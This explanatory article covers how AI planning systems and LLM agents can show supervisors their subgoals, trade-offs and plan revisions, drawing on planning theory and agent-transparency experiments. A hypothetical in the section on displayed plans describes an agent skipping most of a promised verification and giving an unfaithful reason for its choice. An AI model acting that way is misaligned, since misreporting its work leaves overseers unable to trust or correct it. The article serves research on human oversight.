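# How AI planning systems can show human supervisors their subgoals, trade-offs and reasons for changing plans

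## What is there to see in an AI planning system?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out, before acting, which actions will achieve a goal. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date its beginnings to about 1966, when researchers needed to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute's planner for the robot Shakey, followed in 1971, and textbooks still teach a simplified form of its notation. Other kinds of program now do similar work. Neural networks trained by reward can carry out tasks that take many steps. So can LLM agents, which are large language models (networks trained to produce text) that use tools, step by step, to pursue a goal someone gave them.

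An AI planning system that does consequential work usually has a supervisor, a person who can approve, correct, interrupt or later review what it does. The supervisor seldom built the system. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes between a planner's end user, the designer of its model of the world and the designer of its algorithm, and adds that the two designers are different people in most real applications. A supervisor is generally in the end user's position and has to judge the system by what appears on a screen.

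### A database to move

Suppose a company must move its customer database to a new server over a weekend, and gives the job to an AI agent. The goal is the condition that must hold at the end, which here is that by Monday morning the company's applications run on the new server with every customer record present. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the system aims to reach on the way to its goal. This job has four: a complete backup exists, a copy of the data is on the new server, the copy has been checked against the original, and the applications have moved over. A plan is a series of actions that should lead from the present situation to the goal. One subgoal may take a single command or several hundred, so a list of subgoals can be much shorter than a list of actions for the same plan.

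The company wants little downtime, low cost and no lost records, but it cannot have the best of all three. It could close the database to new entries while the agent copies it, which is simple and safe but takes the shop offline for hours. Or the agent could copy the data while customers keep ordering, then transfer whatever changed in the meantime. This reduces downtime but requires renting extra capacity, and any order missed by both passes is lost. Choosing between these methods is a trade-off, which means giving up some of one objective to gain more of another.

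On Saturday night the integrity check fails. The agent has counted the records in both databases, and the new one is 212 short. This failure is a revision trigger, an event or condition that makes a system change its plan or subgoals. The agent might copy the affected table again, start over from the backup, or postpone the switch to another weekend, which would also mean missing the deadline in its assigned goal.

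### Where to find these things in four kinds of system

A symbolic planner stores all of this in data structures that a person can inspect. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a person in a locked house. Three yes-or-no facts (whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys and whether the door is locked) make eight possible states. The goal is to be outside with the keys, and one plan that works is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. The person has to get the keys first because unlocking the door requires them.

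In symbols, a planner may apply an action *a* in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the state that follows is

*s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*).

The database move fits the same form:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | old server in use | backup exists | – |
| Copy | backup exists | copy exists | – |
| Verify | copy exists | copy verified | – |
| Switch | copy verified, old server in use | new server in use | old server in use |

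The planner starts with one fact, "old server in use", and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to "new server in use". Each action meets a precondition of the next, so only one order works.

The preconditions of the actions already contain the subgoals, so nobody has to write them down separately. A planner that searches backward shows them as it works. It starts from the goal, finds an action that would achieve it, and replaces what that action adds with the action's preconditions. "New server in use" is replaced by "copy verified", then "copy exists", then "backup exists", until only facts that hold at the start remain. Planners that search forward from the starting state are more common, according to Aiello and Georgievski, because good rules of thumb for guiding the search are easier to design for them. They output only a list of actions, so someone who wants the subgoals must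 work them out from the preconditions afterwards.

A planner's trade-offs are visible in the costs it uses. In the general definition that Chakraborti and colleagues give, each step from one state to another has a cost, and a plan's cost is the sum of its steps. Say the offline copy means six hours of downtime and no extra spending, while the live copy means twenty minutes of downtime and $900 for additional capacity. If the company values an hour of downtime at $100, the offline copy costs $600 and the live copy about $933, so the planner picks the offline copy. At $200 an hour, the offline copy costs $1,200 and the live copy about $967, so it picks the live copy. The choice changes at roughly $159 an hour. Whoever set the hourly value therefore settled the trade-off, perhaps months earlier, and the risk of lost records won't affect the choice unless someone puts a price on that too. *Explainable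 Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) likewise notes that a longer but cheaper plan may be better or worse than its rival, depending on what time and money are worth.

Classical planning leaves out revision triggers because it assumes that each action has exactly one outcome and that only the planned actions change the world. Under those assumptions, "verify" always produces "copy verified", and no plan needs revising. Real servers don't meet these assumptions, so a working system also has to monitor execution and compare the facts it expected with the facts it observes. When the count comes up 212 short, "copy verified" is missing and the switch has lost a precondition. According to Fox and colleagues, a person who asks why replanning is necessary is asking what the plan depended on that has turned out not to hold. A symbolic planner with a monitor can answer by naming a single fact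 and the action that needed it.

These structures can be too large for a person to read, even when a person can open them. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which the single action "load" has 45 million possible versions.

Hierarchical planning, usually called *hierarchical task network planning*, adds a layer that is closer to how people talk about work. Designers describe compound tasks, which break down into smaller tasks, and primitive tasks, which the system can carry out directly. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a task network as a set of tasks with constraints on them, and a method as a compound task paired with a task network that can replace it. For the weekend job, one method would replace "move the database" with "back up", "copy", "verify" and "switch", constrained to run in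 that order. "Copy" could have two methods, one offline and one live. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain.

Here people wrote and named the subgoals, so a supervisor can probably follow them. Strictly, a subgoal is a condition to reach rather than a task to do, but each task here has an obvious condition attached. The trade-off is a choice between two methods for the same task. If a check fails, the planner can go back up the tree to the nearest compound task that has another method available. Aiello and Georgievski report that the approach is controversial because its domain knowledge already contains much of the solution, so the sensible-looking structure may owe more to the designer than to the planner's reasoning. The finished plan is formally just the sequence of primitive tasks, so unless the system keeps the tree and displays it, the supervisor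 gets the same bare list that a forward-searching planner produces.

A trained policy has no such list. Chakraborti and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from each state to the action to take in it. One could write out the mapping for a tiny problem as a lookup table, but for anything larger, engineers usually train a neural network to replace the table, letting it act many times and adjusting it according to a numerical reward. If such a network ran the migration, it would receive a description of the servers and output "copy table 14", then receive the new description and output the next command. The goal exists only as the reward that the engineers used in training, the trade-off between downtime and cost exists as the relative size of two terms in that reward, and no component of the program is labelled "subgoal".

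The idea of revising a plan also fits such a system poorly. A failed integrity check is just another state, and the mapping already assigns it an action, good or bad. An observer who sees the system stop and copy a table again may well call this a change of plan, although there was no written plan to change. Something that deserves to be called a plan might still form inside the network, and researchers examine its internal activity to find out.

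LLM agents at first seem the easiest AI planning systems to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Commonly, the model receives a goal as text and first writes a plan, often as a numbered list. It then issues a command, gets the result back as text, and chooses the next command based on everything so far. It may also write out some reasoning before a step, which is called its chain of thought. The record of stated reasoning, actions and results is called the trace.

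An LLM agent's goal, subgoals and often its reasons are written in plain English. Anyone can understand "Step 3: verify that record counts match on both servers" without training. But because the text is free-form, it is only a weak guarantee of what the agent will do. A program executing a symbolic plan takes its next action from the plan and can refuse to run an action whose preconditions fail. An LLM agent's plan is just part of the text the model reads before it produces its next command. The plan influences that command, probably a good deal, but unless developers build a separate check, nothing stops the model from issuing the switch command before step 3 is done. The text includes trade-offs only if the model happened to write about them. A revision trigger, such as the line reporting 212 missing records, will be somewhere in the trace, perhaps a few thousand lines down, and the model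 may respond with a new numbered list or just start doing something else.

### The displayed plan, the actions and the internal process

"The plan" of such a system can therefore mean three things, and much confusion about supervising AI comes from mixing them up. The displayed plan is what the supervisor sees. The actions taken are what the system did to the servers, as recorded in the log of commands and results. The internal process is the computation that selected those actions.

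Suppose the displayed plan for the migration lists a full verification before the switch, but the command log shows that the agent counted records in only three of forty tables before switching. A supervisor can catch this by comparing the plan with the log. The failure is one of plan adherence, the degree to which an agent's actions carry out the steps of the displayed plan. Several research groups have measured how far agents fall short of full adherence.

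Now suppose the agent did check all forty tables, so its list matches the log, and it explained that it would switch on Sunday because fewer customers order then. The model may have chosen Sunday because a sample schedule in its instructions used Sunday, and then produced a plausible reason. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour, and comparing the list with the log doesn't measure it. The supervisor might not notice the problem until a week when Sunday is the busiest day and the agent picks it again.

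A symbolic planner can display the same data structure that the machine executes, but even a correct plan does not show why the planner chose it. Fox and colleagues distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions. They mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep supply within thermal limits at the evening peak, when demand would be too high for the network to change its configuration. An operator reading the plan would see the action but could easily miss the reason for it, which lay several hours later. A programmer can at least trace such a decision because, according to Fox and colleagues, most planners make each choice by a fixed and repeatable rule. They also warn that the person asking rarely wants a list of the algorithm's steps. Engineers have no comparable rule to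 consult in a large neural network, and a trained policy does not even provide a plan to display unless someone builds a second program to produce one.

The accuracy of a displayed plan matters much less while a person watches every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, by default requires the user to approve each action by hand, so in a task of a dozen actions the user sees what the agent does even if its plan was wrong. Anthropic notes that this kind of approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that systems of several agents now operate for hours on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. This is the company's own count, and an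 hour of agent runtime is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, but the figure does indicate how much there is to supervise. If the entire research staff did nothing but follow the agents in real time, one agent each, they would cover less than a third of what the agents did.

Supervisors in that position rely on the displayed plan because it is short. The company's database manager reads and approves it on Friday. If the agent then checks only three tables before switching, the plan on her screen will still list a full verification on Monday, and she may first hear about the missing orders from customers.

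## What does a supervisor need to know, and what happens when it is shown?

A supervisor can approve an AI planning system's plan, edit it, interrupt the work, take the work over, or investigate afterwards. Each decision depends on different facts. The database manager who approves the migration on Friday afternoon is judging a plan before any work has started. A colleague who takes over at three on Sunday morning needs to know the state of two half-connected servers.

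To approve the plan, the manager checks that it has the right subgoals in the right order, with the copy verified before the switch. If the agent chose the live copy over the offline one, she needs to see that choice and what the company gives up. She also needs to know what the agent will do if verification fails, especially whether it may miss the Monday deadline without asking her.

To edit the plan, a supervisor needs all of this and the dependencies between steps. If she deletes the backup to save two hours, the copy step loses its precondition. If she wants to reconsider the price of downtime, it helps to know that the choice of method changes at about $159 an hour, so raising the figure from $100 to $150 would not change the plan.

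A supervisor who interrupts the agent has little time to read, and needs to know which step is running and whether it is safe to stop there. Stopping during the copy does little harm, but stopping halfway through the switch between servers may leave some applications writing orders to the old server and others to the new one. Someone who takes over from the agent needs to know the current state of the system, which may not match the steps the agent has attempted. An investigator has more time and needs the facts as they were that night, including versions of the plan that the agent later replaced.

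| Decision | Subgoals | Trade-offs | Revision triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The four conditions and their order | The downtime, cost and risk of lost orders under each copying method | What counts as a failed check, and which responses need permission |
| Edit | The steps that depend on the one she wants to change | The hourly price of downtime in use, and the price at which the choice changes | The limits she can set, such as how many missing records should stop the switch |
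| Interrupt | The step now running, and whether both servers still work if it stops | The cost of an hour's pause against the cost of going on | The failed check, as soon as it happens, and the agent's next step |
| Take over | Conditions that hold, steps half done, steps that nobody can undo | The options still open, and the time and money already spent | What failed, and what the agent has tried since |
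| Investigate | Every version of the plan, with times | The options and prices the agent had at the time, and who set the prices | What the agent observed before each change, and whether it alerted anyone |

Supervisors have fewer of these decisions to make as a system does more on its own. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a ten-step scale of automation from earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues. At the fifth step, the system acts only if a person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a fixed time to veto before it acts, and at the seventh, it acts first and reports afterwards. If a company moves its agent from the fifth step to the seventh, its supervisors can no longer approve or edit individual actions and can only interrupt, take over or investigate.

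### Actions, reasons and projected outcomes

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would say that the supervisor needs situation awareness: a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness divides it into three levels. A person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects how the situation will develop. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used her theory to set out what a machine should display. Their scheme is the SAT model, after the initials of the title, and it also has three levels:

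- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the migration this might be "Copying table 14 of 40; verification comes next."
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. An example would be "Live copy chosen because downtime is priced at $200 an hour."
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the chance of success and any uncertainty about the projection. The agent might estimate that it will finish by 4 a.m. and add that it can't predict how many orders will arrive during the copy.

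Later experimenters often treat uncertainty as a separate layer on top of level 3.

Each of Endsley's levels of knowledge depends on the one below it, but the levels of the SAT model describe what is on the screen, and according to Chen and colleagues a supervisor may not always need all three. An operator short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without seeing the reasoning. This fits the case of interruption, where the manager mostly needs to know what the agent is about to do and what will happen as a result.

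Subgoals belong at level 1 and trade-offs mostly at level 2, but revision triggers don't belong to a single level. On Friday, the possibility that an integrity check will fail is one of the uncertainties at level 3. By Saturday night the check has failed, and that failure is the reason, at level 2, for a new plan at level 1. A display that updates only the list of steps would therefore leave out the reason for the change.

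*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) revised the model to account for changing plans. In this dynamic version, the agent replans when its progress doesn't match the projected outcome, and the new plan changes its reasoning and projections. The revision also made communication two-way. Suppose an agent has planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that the third no longer matters. If the agent lists its constraints, the operator can tell it to drop that one. Without the list, the operator may never realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

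Chen and colleagues argue that a good display of an unreliable agent should lower trust, so they don't judge a display by whether it makes people trust the agent more. They instead use four outcomes from signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit, accepting a wrong one is a false alarm, overriding a correct one is a miss, and overriding a wrong one is a correct rejection. They add a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides the agent but then makes a different wrong choice. A supervisor who approves everything gets every hit and no correct rejections, so an experiment has to count both.

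### What other models include

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes in detail a broader list that J. B. Lyons proposed in 2013. Half of the list concerns what a robot should convey about itself: the purpose it was built for, its current task and progress, how it analyses information and reaches decisions, and how it senses its surroundings. The other half concerns the people it works with: who is responsible for which task, and whether the robot can detect that its operator is tired or distressed.

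Some of this would matter in the migration, although the three SAT levels might not cover it. An agent that verifies a copy by counting records will pass a table that has every record even if half of them are corrupted. The manager can allow for this only if she knows how the agent checks. Lyons gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over when someone has compromised the ground sensors. The manager also needs to know who is responsible for what, since she may assume that the agent verifies the data while the agent's instructions leave verification to her.

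Another scheme, the Coactive System Model, uses the terms observability, predictability and directability. Roughly, observability means that a person can see what the system is doing, and predictability means that they can anticipate what it will do. These are close to levels 1 and 3 of the SAT model. Directability means that a person can redirect the system, which requires controls as well as displays. A manager who sees that the agent is about to switch servers too early can't act on that information without a way to stop the switch. Chen and colleagues recommend directability for interfaces, along with a "what if" mode for comparing solutions, but it is not one of their levels.

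Researchers have tested these schemes unevenly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experimental studies. Eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's, and the other eight drew on a mixture of sources. None used the coactive model. The SAT model therefore has the most evidence, but no experiment in the review shows that it works better than the others.

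### Choosing between two recommended plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested all three SAT levels on a decision similar to the manager's on Friday. Participants controlled a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first and second choice of plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first display gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added projected outcomes with their uncertainty.

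In each set of eight missions, the agent was wrong three times, always because of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants could therefore catch the errors by comparing the agent's recommendations with what they had been told.

Performance, trust and participants' ratings of the system's usability rose with each level of transparency. Workload and response time did not increase. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants were best at following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display.

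The displays were cumulative, so the experiment can't show whether projected outcomes would have helped without the reasoning. The final display also added projection and uncertainty together. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with these two separated. Performance was again best with the fullest display and workload again stayed level, but this time participants took longer to respond as the display became fuller. A slower decision would do little harm on Friday afternoon, but it could matter if the agent were seconds away from switching servers.

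Whether an agent's reasons help a supervisor catch its mistakes probably depends on the kind of mistake. They help when the agent has overlooked something she knows. For example, if a manager knows that the marketing department has planned a sale for Sunday, and the display gives "few customers order on Sunday" as the reason, she can see at once that the assumption is false. If the agent has misread a technical result that she can't check, the display could be just as clear and still not help her.

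### Giving reasons for a change of route

Wright and colleagues studied complacency, the tendency to go along with a machine without checking it. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city, and an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route when there might be danger ahead. Participants could accept a change or keep the original route. Messages from their commander sometimes showed that the original route was now safe, and then they should have rejected the change. They also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer questions about the situation, while a new message arrived about every thirty seconds.

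RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three missions, six of them wrong. The first experiment had three groups of 20 participants. One group received only the recommendation. The second also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third received the reason and the age of the information behind it, for instance that the fog report was one hour old.

| What the agent's message contained | Average number of wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | Average time taken when accepting a wrong one |
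|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 8.0 seconds |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 6.1 seconds |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 7.9 seconds |

A few words of explanation cut participants' acceptance of wrong recommendations by almost two-thirds, but the age of the information then reversed most of that gain. Without reasons, participants accepted just over half of the wrong recommendations, about the same as random guessing. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six were in the group without reasons.

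The report offers two explanations for the third group's results. The extra information may have overwhelmed people, or they may not have known what to make of it. An hour-old report of fog could mean the fog has cleared or spread, and the message did not help them decide which. The second explanation seems more likely. The age of a report takes two words to state, and Bhaskara, who reviewed the early RoboLeader studies, found no sign that greater transparency made participants feel their workload was heavier. The simulation also paused after they acknowledged a recommendation, so they could take as long as they wanted to choose.

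The two groups that accepted more wrong recommendations also reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that received only the reason, according to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues. A company that chose a display by asking supervisors how much they trusted the agent would have picked one of the two worse versions.

The decision times are also a warning, though a weaker one. The eleven people in the reason-only group who accepted at least one wrong recommendation did so about two seconds faster than their counterparts without reasons. Wright and colleagues suggest that they may have deliberated less. A plausible reason may have stopped some of them from looking further.

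In the second experiment, participants also saw information about the alternative route, which participants in the first had not seen. Giving reasons had little effect on complacency, though adding the age of the information still seemed to increase it, and results depended more on the individual. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that when RoboLeader gave reasons, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency performed worse than the others. Without reasons, the two groups performed alike. Reasoning information helped most when people had little other information and could tell what it meant.

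For the migration, this is a reason not to give the manager only a timestamp. If the agent reports "212 records missing, count taken at 1:40", she has to work out whether orders that arrived after 1:40 explain the gap. The agent could instead report that the old server was closed to orders when it made the count, which rules out that explanation, or it could count again.

### Watching without deciding

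Another Army project, the Autonomous Squad Member, simulated a small robot that carries supplies alongside soldiers on foot. Participants followed its progress on a display and answered questions about it, but did not have to approve or correct anything. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw its reasoning, shown as areas of the map that would help or hinder it, and the third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The researchers had predicted that each addition would improve situation awareness, but they found no significant difference in awareness or workload. Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group.

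Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Selkowitz and colleagues had every participant use four versions of a redesigned display. When the display added projections to the status and reasoning, participants better understood the robot's reasons and better predicted its future state. The effect on understanding was modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve awareness further, and workload stayed the same.

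Projections improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons, which is odd because the display already gave those reasons at level 2. Perhaps seeing that the robot was projected to run low on fuel made it clearer why fuel had determined its route. If so, reasons and outcomes are less separate for someone using the display than they are in theory, and a supervisor may understand a trade-off best when she sees what it leads to.

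### Seventeen studies together

van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments in safety-critical work, covering publications from 2000 to the start of 2021. After removing duplicates they had 1,575 papers, of which 17 met their conditions. Just over half (53%) came from the military, mostly concerning drones and support for ground troops. The rest concerned cars, civil defence, aviation, nuclear power and robotics.

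The overall trend favoured transparency, but it varied with the task:

| What participants did | Studies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to an agent's proposals | 6 | More correct acceptances and rejections, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervised automation and intervened when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance and lower workload, with exceptions |
| Monitored only | 6 | No clear pattern, and little data on performance |

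These categories correspond only partly to the five decisions. The evidence is best for approving proposals, and there is some for interrupting and taking over. None of the categories includes reading a record after the event, so the last row of the table of information needs is supported only by argument.

Even the result for proposals needs some care. Three of those studies found better judgements of which proposals to accept, one found no effect, and none found a decline. But the review excluded technical reports, such as those by Wright and colleagues on the RoboLeader experiments, where accuracy declined with the fullest message. In another study, airline pilots who judged proposed diversions to other landing sites checked the plans less when the display was more transparent. They may have checked less because the display already answered their questions, which would save a supervisor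 time, or because it looked convincing, which would lead a supervisor to miss errors.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without training in the job. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants, and the papers reported their statistics so differently that van de Merwe and colleagues could not make a rigorous quantitative comparison. They therefore based their conclusion on the direction of each result and did not estimate how much a supervisor gains. One experiment found better situation awareness when researchers tested what participants knew, but not when participants rated their own awareness, possibly because self-ratings mostly measure confidence.

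A more basic objection comes from two earlier reviews, which van de Merwe and colleagues summarise. Each covered five experiments, with two in common. The reviewers found that more transparency did not reliably produce better performance, and that researchers had built the levels of the SAT model differently. Several of the experiments described above bear them out:

| Experiment | What participants saw as reasoning | What the fullest display added |
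|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasoning behind the recommended plans | Projected outcomes with uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues | One cause, such as fog | The age of the information |
| Boyce and colleagues | Areas of the map that would help or hinder the robot | Projected status and uncertainty |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | The top priority behind the robot's action, such as saving time | Projected outcomes, then uncertainty |

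"High transparency" meant two extra words about a past report in the RoboLeader experiments, but a forecast in the study by Mercado and colleagues. The two results can both be right, but they are weak evidence about transparency in general. Bhaskara found similarly mixed results in five early studies of showing uncertainty. Showing it raised trust in one study, had no effect on trust in another, and lowered usability ratings in a third. Displays may still be useful, but a designer can't choose "level 3" from the model and expect the benefit that another team found.

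Where the information appears may matter as much as which level it belongs to. Skraaning and Jamieson, whose work the review covers, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the displays put information about the automation's activity next to the pumps, valves and other components involved, and spoken messages announced its actions. Operators reported less workload, responded faster and detected more problems. Their reported situation awareness also improved when a spoken message gave both the failed equipment and the cause, but not when it named only the equipment.

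In the third experiment, an agent started up the entire plant from cold. Two separate displays showed its current step, alerts, past actions and next actions, much like an AI agent's activity panel today. The displays did not improve operators' awareness or workload, and operators detected fewer problems and made fewer checks than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have lacked the capacity to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The agent also did far more than the automation in the first two experiments, so the position of the displays may not fully explain the result. Still, on Saturday night, the screen where the manager already watches customers' orders is probably a safer place to report the 212 missing records, with the likely cause in the same message.

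## How can a system show its subgoals?

A system has to produce a plan's subgoals before a designer can decide where to put them on the screen, and a complete record of its steps isn't enough. The first expert systems, which made decisions by applying rules written by people, could print the rules behind any decision. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a major problem with these traces was that they lacked information about the system's general goals and strategy. Similarly, the command log of the database migration may contain thousands of accurate lines without showing that lines 300 to 900 were there to produce a checked copy.

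A display can show more when the plan has more underlying structure. Symbolic planners provide the most structure and LLM agents the least.

### What each step is for

A program can use *causal links* to work out the purpose of a symbolic planner's steps from their preconditions and effects. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a causal link as an action that achieves a fact, the fact itself, and the action that needs that fact as a precondition. For example, a robot might move to a room because it has to be there to prepare an object in that room.

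Tracing each precondition back to the step that made it true reveals the links in the database move. It helps to treat the starting situation as a first step that produces the initial facts, and the goal as a last step that requires the final facts.

| This step | makes this true | for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | old server in use | Back up |
| Back up | backup exists | Copy |
| Copy | copy exists | Verify |
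| Verify | copy verified | Switch |
| Start | old server in use | Switch |
| Switch | new server in use | Goal |

If the manager asks why the plan includes a copy, the program follows the links forward. Verification requires the copy, the switch requires verification, and the switch puts the new server into use. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues call this one of the best-known ways to explain an action. It is better than saying that the action brought the system closer to its goal. Fox and colleagues warn against that answer, which is true of almost any step in any plan.

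The fifth link in the table spans the whole plan, so it is easy to break by accident. Suppose a colleague adds a step that shuts down the old server right after the copy to save a day's rent, but the switch still depends on that server. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) calls a step a "threat" if it might come between the two ends of a link and undo the fact they share. A plan editor that stores the links can flag the threat on Friday and show which step would fail.

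Causal links can explain only what someone put in the model. The model's designer required a backup before the copy step because a botched migration could destroy the only set of customer records, but recorded this only as a precondition. If the manager asks why the plan has a backup, the answer is that the copy step requires one. A manager who tries to delete the backup will find that the planner doesn't allow it, without learning about the risk. Designers could fix this with little effort by writing a sentence of justification beside each precondition.

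### What every plan must include

Causal links describe one plan, whereas a *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011, *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*). Formally, a fact *L* is a landmark if, for every action sequence ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ that reaches the goal, *L* is true after the first *i* actions for some *i* from 0 to *n*. Facts true at the start and facts in the goal are therefore always landmarks.

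The test for any other fact is to remove every action that adds it and check whether the goal can still be reached. Without "verify", nothing produces "copy verified", so the switch can't run and the migration fails. "Copy verified" is therefore a landmark, and by the same test so are "backup exists" and "copy exists".

The test becomes more useful when the planner has a choice. Either copying method produces a copy, but only the live one needs extra capacity. If the planner chooses the live method, a display could combine both kinds of information:

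| Subgoal in this plan | What needs it | Does every plan need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | Copy | Yes |
| Extra capacity rented | Live copy | No, an offline copy does without it |
| Copy exists | Verify | Yes |
| Copy verified | Switch | Yes |
| New server in use | The goal | Yes |

The manager can now see which subgoals the task requires and which one the planner chose. If she objects to the rental, another plan can avoid it, but she can avoid the verification only by changing the rules of the task.

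The last column can also reveal a mistake in the model. If the designer forgot to make "copy verified" a precondition of the switch, a plan could go straight from copying to switching, and the test would give "no" for verification. The manager would have reason to worry even if Friday's plan included the check, because the planner could drop it from the next version.

Landmarks come with an order. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) calls one fact *necessarily* ordered before another if, in every plan, it is true immediately before the other becomes true. For example, "copy verified" is necessarily ordered before "new server in use". Hoffmann and colleagues add *reasonable* orders, which only help avoid wasted effort. In their example with toy blocks, block D sits on block C, and the goal is to have B on D and C on A. A robot can put B on D first, but it will have to take B off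 again to free C. A supervisor who edits a plan can reverse a reasonable order if she accepts the extra work, but reversing a necessary order breaks the plan.

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is in the same class of very hard problems as deciding whether a plan exists, so practical programs use quicker approximations. A fact missing from the program's list may therefore still be unavoidable. The system should find a plan in which the fact is never true before the display puts "no" in the last column.

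Hoffmann and colleagues tried to make planners faster by using landmarks as a series of intermediate targets, and tested this on eight kinds of problem. Two versions of the planner FF ran faster on all eight, sometimes dramatically, and another planner, LPG, ran faster on about half, though the plans were usually slightly longer. These results are good evidence that landmarks divide a task into workable pieces, but only indirect evidence that a person would find those pieces helpful on a screen.

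### Opening and closing a task tree

A hierarchical planner needs less analysis, because its designers named the tasks in advance. If the system keeps the tree of tasks that it built while planning, a display can cut the tree at whatever depth the supervisor wants. For the live method, the upper levels might be:

- Move the database
  - Back up
    - write the backup
    - test that it restores
  - Copy
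    - rent extra capacity
    - copy the tables
    - transfer later changes
  - Verify
    - count the records on both servers
    - compare the counts
  - Switch
    - redirect the applications
    - place a test order

The top level is a one-line summary, the second has four lines and the third has nine. Two of those nine lines expand further, "copy the tables" into 40 steps and "count the records" into 80, one for each table on each server. With the other seven lines, the full plan has 127 steps.

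The display doesn't have to show every part of the plan in the same detail. On Saturday night it could collapse "back up", which is finished, and expand "copy" to show that the agent has done 14 of 40 tables. That takes seven lines and gives someone who may need to interrupt the agent the detail she needs about the current step. Causal links can also work with abstract tasks, as Chakraborti and colleagues note in their survey, so a supervisor looking at four lines could get an answer in terms of those four.

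*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) proposes a similar path from summary to detail, which the user follows by asking questions. The system first argues that the plan as a whole reaches its goals. The user can then ask about a single action, state or goal, and the system answers each type of question from a template. For an action, the answer is that its preconditions hold now, that performing it leads to a certain new state, and that a goal holds in that state. This template suits the switch, which achieves something the company wants. It suits the backup less well because the backup matters here only for what comes later, and the supervisor needs the causal links to see that.

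A task tree is only as informative as its labels. A closed branch labelled "Verify" looks the same whether the method beneath it compares every record or counts the rows in a few tables. Designers choose the labels before anyone runs the planner, and a manager who never opens the branch relies on the label to know what the step involves.

### When a good plan looks wrong

Even a well-organised display can puzzle a supervisor, because she compares the plan with her own idea of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) addresses cases where the planner's model of the task differs from hers. A model consists of the starting facts, the goal, and the actions with their costs. A plan with the lowest possible cost in the planner's model may look wasteful or impossible in hers. The paper argues that an explanation should correct her model,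 and that the best one makes the fewest corrections needed for the plan to look as good as any other.

Write *C*(π, *M*) for the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The system looks for the smallest set of corrections that turns the person's model into a new one, *M̂*, where

*C*(π, *M̂*) = *C*\*(*M̂*).

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to carry a block to another location, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. An observer who knows little about the robot would leave out the tuck and finish in three steps. The observer's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

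1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
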